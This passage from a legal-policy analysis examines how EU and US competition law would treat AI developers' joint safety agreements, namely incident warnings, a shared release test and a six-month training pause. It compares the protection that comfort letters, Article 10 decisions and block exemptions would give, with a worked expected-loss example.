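The developers could again point to the AI Act to show the EU's interest, but officials would hear objections. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) quotes two European companies objecting to American calls for a slowdown. Ben Brooks of the German AI company Black Forest Labs warned in September 2026 that using "arbitrary thresholds" to enforce a gap between large labs and new entrants would chill open innovation. Mistral, the leading French developer, accused incumbents of seeking regulation that would favour them over their competitors. The same arguments would apply to a release test that smaller companies could not afford to run.

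In their request, the developers would have to explain how they chose the pass mark, which current models would fail, how long a failure would delay a release and who could overrule the result. The answers would include each company's release plans. If the four put those plans in a shared file, they would be exchanging the sort of information that competition law restricts competitors from sharing. Each should therefore send its plans directly to the Commission.

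The Commission would probably want independent testers, a published pass mark and access for non-members on fair terms. It could not simply reuse the 15% cap from the carmakers' letter. According to Hogan Lovells' *Officially liked*, unnamed officials told the press that they did not rule out 20% in future cases, but the four developers supply 70% of the market. The developers would have to show that the test needs members with such a large market share to work, and that models which pass still compete on price, quality and everything else.

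The contract should also make the release test's pass mark a minimum and let any developer hold back a model that passes. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had technology that could clean better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on using it. A common release test could have a similar effect if all four developers came to treat the pass mark as good enough. Hua and Belfield call responsible development an essential competitive parameter for AI companies, which gives the Commission a reason to protect competition on safety.

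Seven months is probably optimistic for a question this difficult. If the next models were due in June, the developers could run the test and publish the results while they waited, and each company would decide alone whether to release its model. They could add the binding promise once they had a letter.

An ad hoc comfort letter is realistic only for a narrower emergency measure, such as blocking one capability for 30 days. An Article 10 decision is more plausible here than for the other two agreements, because a binding safety test is a new type of agreement and other industries might copy it. But the Commission's likely reasons for avoiding such decisions would apply here too.

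### Agreement C: a six-month pause

Officials could reasonably treat the pause as an ordinary limit on output that raises no novel question. The developers could answer that the pause's purpose is new, but that would draw attention to the part of the agreement most likely to be unlawful.

The EU's interest in a pause is also disputed. Von der Leyen offered to support efforts to pace frontier AI development, but Loeve and colleagues report that Germany's digital ministry called stopping AI development unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, thought American companies wanted to make "everyone behind them slow down". The Commission does not need either government's approval to send a letter. But it can answer only if doing so fits its enforcement priorities, and few officials would want to prioritise an agreement that two of the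 largest member states would probably dislike.

Lescure's criticism does not fully apply to agreement C, which slows only the four leading companies. Mistral could keep training and would have six months to catch up. If anyone in Europe lost money, it would more likely be customers who had to wait for better models.

The request would need to cover planned training runs, chip orders, budgets and how the developers would check that nobody cheats. The Commission could use all of this information against them if it refused to issue a letter. American plaintiffs could also ask a US court to order the developers to hand over their copies of the request.

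The Commission might ask for an automatic end date, complete freedom to sell and improve existing models, and an independent auditor to verify computing use. A trigger controlled by a public authority would help most. Even with all these safeguards, the four would train fewer large models than they otherwise would, so a favourable letter is unlikely.

Timing is an even bigger problem. If the developers paused in January, they would finish in July, a month before the expected answer, and would no longer be eligible for a letter. If they waited until August, the harm they feared might already have happened.

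The Commission could conceivably issue an ad hoc comfort letter only if it had asked for the pause itself. A favourable Article 10 decision would almost certainly take longer than six months. Commission antitrust investigations average five years, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), although firms that want a decision would cooperate more than those resisting one. A late decision could still protect the developers against claims over their past conduct and help them plan another pause.

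### What each route would remove

The table compares the routes, assuming that the developers obtain the protection in question and that the facts stay the same.

| Route | 1. Commission fine | 2. Commission order to stop | 3. National authority | 4. National courts | 5. Outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, awaiting a decision (until 2004) | Removed | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
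| Block exemption | Removed | Reduced | Reduced | Removed | Untouched |
| Finding of inapplicability (Article 10) | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Untouched |
| Ad hoc comfort letter | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched |
| Guidance letter | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched |

The entries for national authorities and courts under Article 10 depend on the stronger reading of that article, which no court has confirmed. Two of the entries for a block exemption are only "reduced" because the Commission or a national authority can still withdraw its benefit for the future.

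For a guidance letter, "reduced" means much more against a Commission fine than in a damages case.

### Damages claims after a favourable letter

Suppose the Commission approves the release test, and a German bank later sues the four developers, claiming that it paid €30 million more for older software because they had withheld a model. The court could disagree with the Commission and hold each developer liable for the full amount.

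The letter would still help the developers indirectly by making an official finding of infringement unlikely. Without such a finding, the bank would have to prove the infringement on its own. That is expensive, so many customers would not try, though a large customer with a large loss might.

### US law after a favourable letter

A guidance letter would not give the developers a defence in the United States. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), London reinsurers sued in the United States argued that British law allowed their conduct. The US Supreme Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws, because the reinsurers could obey both. AI developers with a guidance letter would be in the same position, because the letter permits an agreement without requiring it.

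The Supreme Court has also rejected safety as a justification for restricting competition. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable. One of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) thought this judgment arguably prevents US agencies from weighing lost competition against safety.

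This would be a serious problem for the pause and a considerable one for the release test. It would matter much less for warnings, because companies that warn one another about dangers can still compete in every other way.

Developers have asked for help with American antitrust law, so far without visible success. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could be illegal. AI companies also approached federal regulators about a broad exemption, but the administration regarded the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Given that view, a letter from Brussels might even draw American officials' attention to the developers, as happened to the carmakers.

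### Companies that join later

The Commission would almost certainly require open membership, so the four developers should expect others to join. If a fifth developer joined the release test in 2028, it could show the Commission that it had followed the published conditions, and a fine would then look unfair. But it would not have the promise on fines that the original four received as applicants.

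It might not get its own letter either, because the question would no longer be novel. Small companies would suffer most, because they are the most likely to join late and the least able to pay for a legal analysis.

The original four members could also lose their protection by admitting a fifth company, even though the Commission had required them to admit it. If the letter was based on a combined market share of 70% and the new member raised it to 80%, the facts would have changed, perhaps materially. The four should therefore ask the Commission to set a higher market-share ceiling in the letter and to cover later members too.

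### When models or markets change

A guidance letter can become useless much faster in AI than in ports. *Competition in Generative AI*, a paper by the EU policy institute cep, argues that competition in generative AI can reverse several times during an investigation of three to five years. A letter valid for five years, like the one on port equipment, could therefore be out of date long before it expired.

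The release test would also change because developers would have to replace its tasks as models learned to solve them. Each new version might differ from the one the Commission had approved. Developers could reduce this problem by describing in the request how an independent body would update the test, so that the letter covers the update procedure as well as the first version.

The pause's compute limit could become obsolete if developers found ways to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation. The limit would still restrict training but prevent much less harm, and the Commission could then conclude that it no longer served its purpose. The warning agreement is the least vulnerable, because its benefit does not depend on any particular test or market share.

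cep proposes that the Commission's competition department carry out monthly, partly automated assessments of the AI market and coordinate with the AI Office. It wants these mainly to improve enforcement, but they could also help officials tell the holders of a letter that its facts were out of date.

### What a letter is worth to one developer

Suppose one of the four developers wants to know how much a guidance letter on the release test would reduce its expected loss, meaning each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Its turnover is €20 billion, so the Commission could fine it at most €2 billion, and its lawyers assume half of that. They expect €200 million in costs if the Commission orders the test to end, and €300 million if a national authority acts. They put European damages at €600 million and American damages at €1.5 billion, three times the €500 million of harm.

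The probabilities below are also assumptions. Nobody has enough cases to estimate them properly.

| Exposure | Loss if it happens | Chance without a letter | Expected loss | Chance with a letter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commission fine | €1,000m | 2% | €20m | 0.2% | €2m |
| 2. Order to stop | €200m | 3% | €6m | 1% | €2m |
| 3. National authority | €300m | 1% | €3m | 0.5% | €1.5m |
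| 4. National courts | €600m | 2% | €12m | 1% | €6m |
| 5. US damages | €1,500m | 4% | €60m | 4% | €60m |
| Total | | | €101m | | €71.5m |

The letter lowers the expected loss by €29.5 million, or 29%. The expected loss within the EU falls by nearly three quarters, from €41 million to €11.5 million, but the €60 million from the United States does not change.

The result therefore depends most on the chance of losing in an American court. If that chance were 1% instead of 4%, the letter would reduce the total by 53%. At 8%, the reduction would be only 18%. The other assumptions matter less. The reduction would be 39% if the Commission imposed the maximum fine, and 23% if the letter had no effect on European damages claims.

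The table leaves out the risk that asking for a letter and being refused makes a fine more likely. If the developer has an even chance of receiving a letter and would go ahead with the test even after a refusal, the possible letter is worth half of €29.5 million, or about €15 million. A refusal that raised the chance of a €1 billion fine from 2% to about 5% would cancel that benefit. For an agreement with a 20% chance of a letter, a rise of 0.7 percentage points would be enough to cancel it. This is a strong reason not to request a letter for the pause, unless the developers are willing to abandon the plan if the Commission reacts badly.

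A cautious board may also care more about the worst outcome than the average one. Even with the letter, the developer still faces a 4% chance of losing €1.5 billion in the United States. Some directors would accept that risk for a safer industry, while others would refuse no matter how small the expected loss was.

### Whether a letter is enough

Those who consider a letter sufficient argue that the Commission is the enforcer that matters in Europe and that others rarely contradict it. The German authority and the Commission agreed about the carmakers' group, and nobody has publicly challenged either of the 2025 letters in court.

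Lawyers also see signs that the Commission wants to help. Hogan Lovells thinks there is a good chance that similar letters will follow for AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, the Commission's recent treatment of a sustainability agreement between farmers suggests a more flexible approach to non-economic benefits. The farmers' case is less useful to AI developers because farmers have their own exemption.

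Most of the experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce also preferred guidance to an exemption. They were discussing American law, but their reasons apply in Europe too. One feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas an agency can easily amend or withdraw its guidance. Another noted that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition.

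A cautious board may object to that flexibility, because a company cannot safely base a ten-year plan on guidance that an agency can easily withdraw. The Commission has also issued only two letters, both about purchasing, and few customers had any reason to challenge them. The lack of challenges is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a group of companies delayed a popular AI model.

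Supporters of a binding system can point to merger review, in which large companies must notify the European Commission of a merger before completing it. The Commission received 384 merger notifications in 2025 and adopted 325 decisions, 88% of them under a simplified procedure. Its reviews have legal deadlines, normally 25 working days for the first phase. A similar procedure limited to AI safety agreements would involve far fewer cases, so the old backlog of notifications is a weak argument against it. The stronger objection is that every other industry would ask for the same treatment.

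Those who favour a letter have the better case on the warning agreement. The four developers could probably begin without one, and good drafting can reduce the main risks. Legislation would take years and add little. Hua and Belfield point out that sharing incidents can benefit every participant, so outsiders have less reason to suspect a disguised cartel, particularly if they can join.

The two sides are most evenly matched on the release test. A letter would be useful for the first year or two, while the developers learned whether the test worked and what customers lost because of it. Companies that wanted to keep the test permanently would need something that also protected companies that joined later and bound national courts.

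A block exemption would do both, and the Commission might not need new powers to adopt one. A 1971 Council regulation lets the Commission exempt agreements on the application of standards. The Commission has used that regulation for research and specialisation agreements but never for standards. It is debatable whether "application of standards" includes a promise not to release a product. Writing the exemption would probably take more than a year. Developers could ask the Commission for a letter now and propose the exemption at the same time, much as Volkswagen did with licensing groups.

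The sceptics are right that a letter would not be enough for the pause. The Commission would probably refuse to issue one, and the developers would face their largest risks in American courts anyway. An Article 10 decision would not remove those risks either, so it would not satisfy a board that feared them.

A law would help most if it let a public authority order the pause. The developers would then have no agreement to defend in Europe. In the United States, they could argue that a foreign government had compelled them, but this argument would cover only conduct within the EU. An order would also answer an objection from Kristian Kersting, an AI professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, who told Loeve and colleagues that it is "no longer genuine regulation" when a few companies decide what is dangerous, choose their own inspectors and demand an exemption from competition law.
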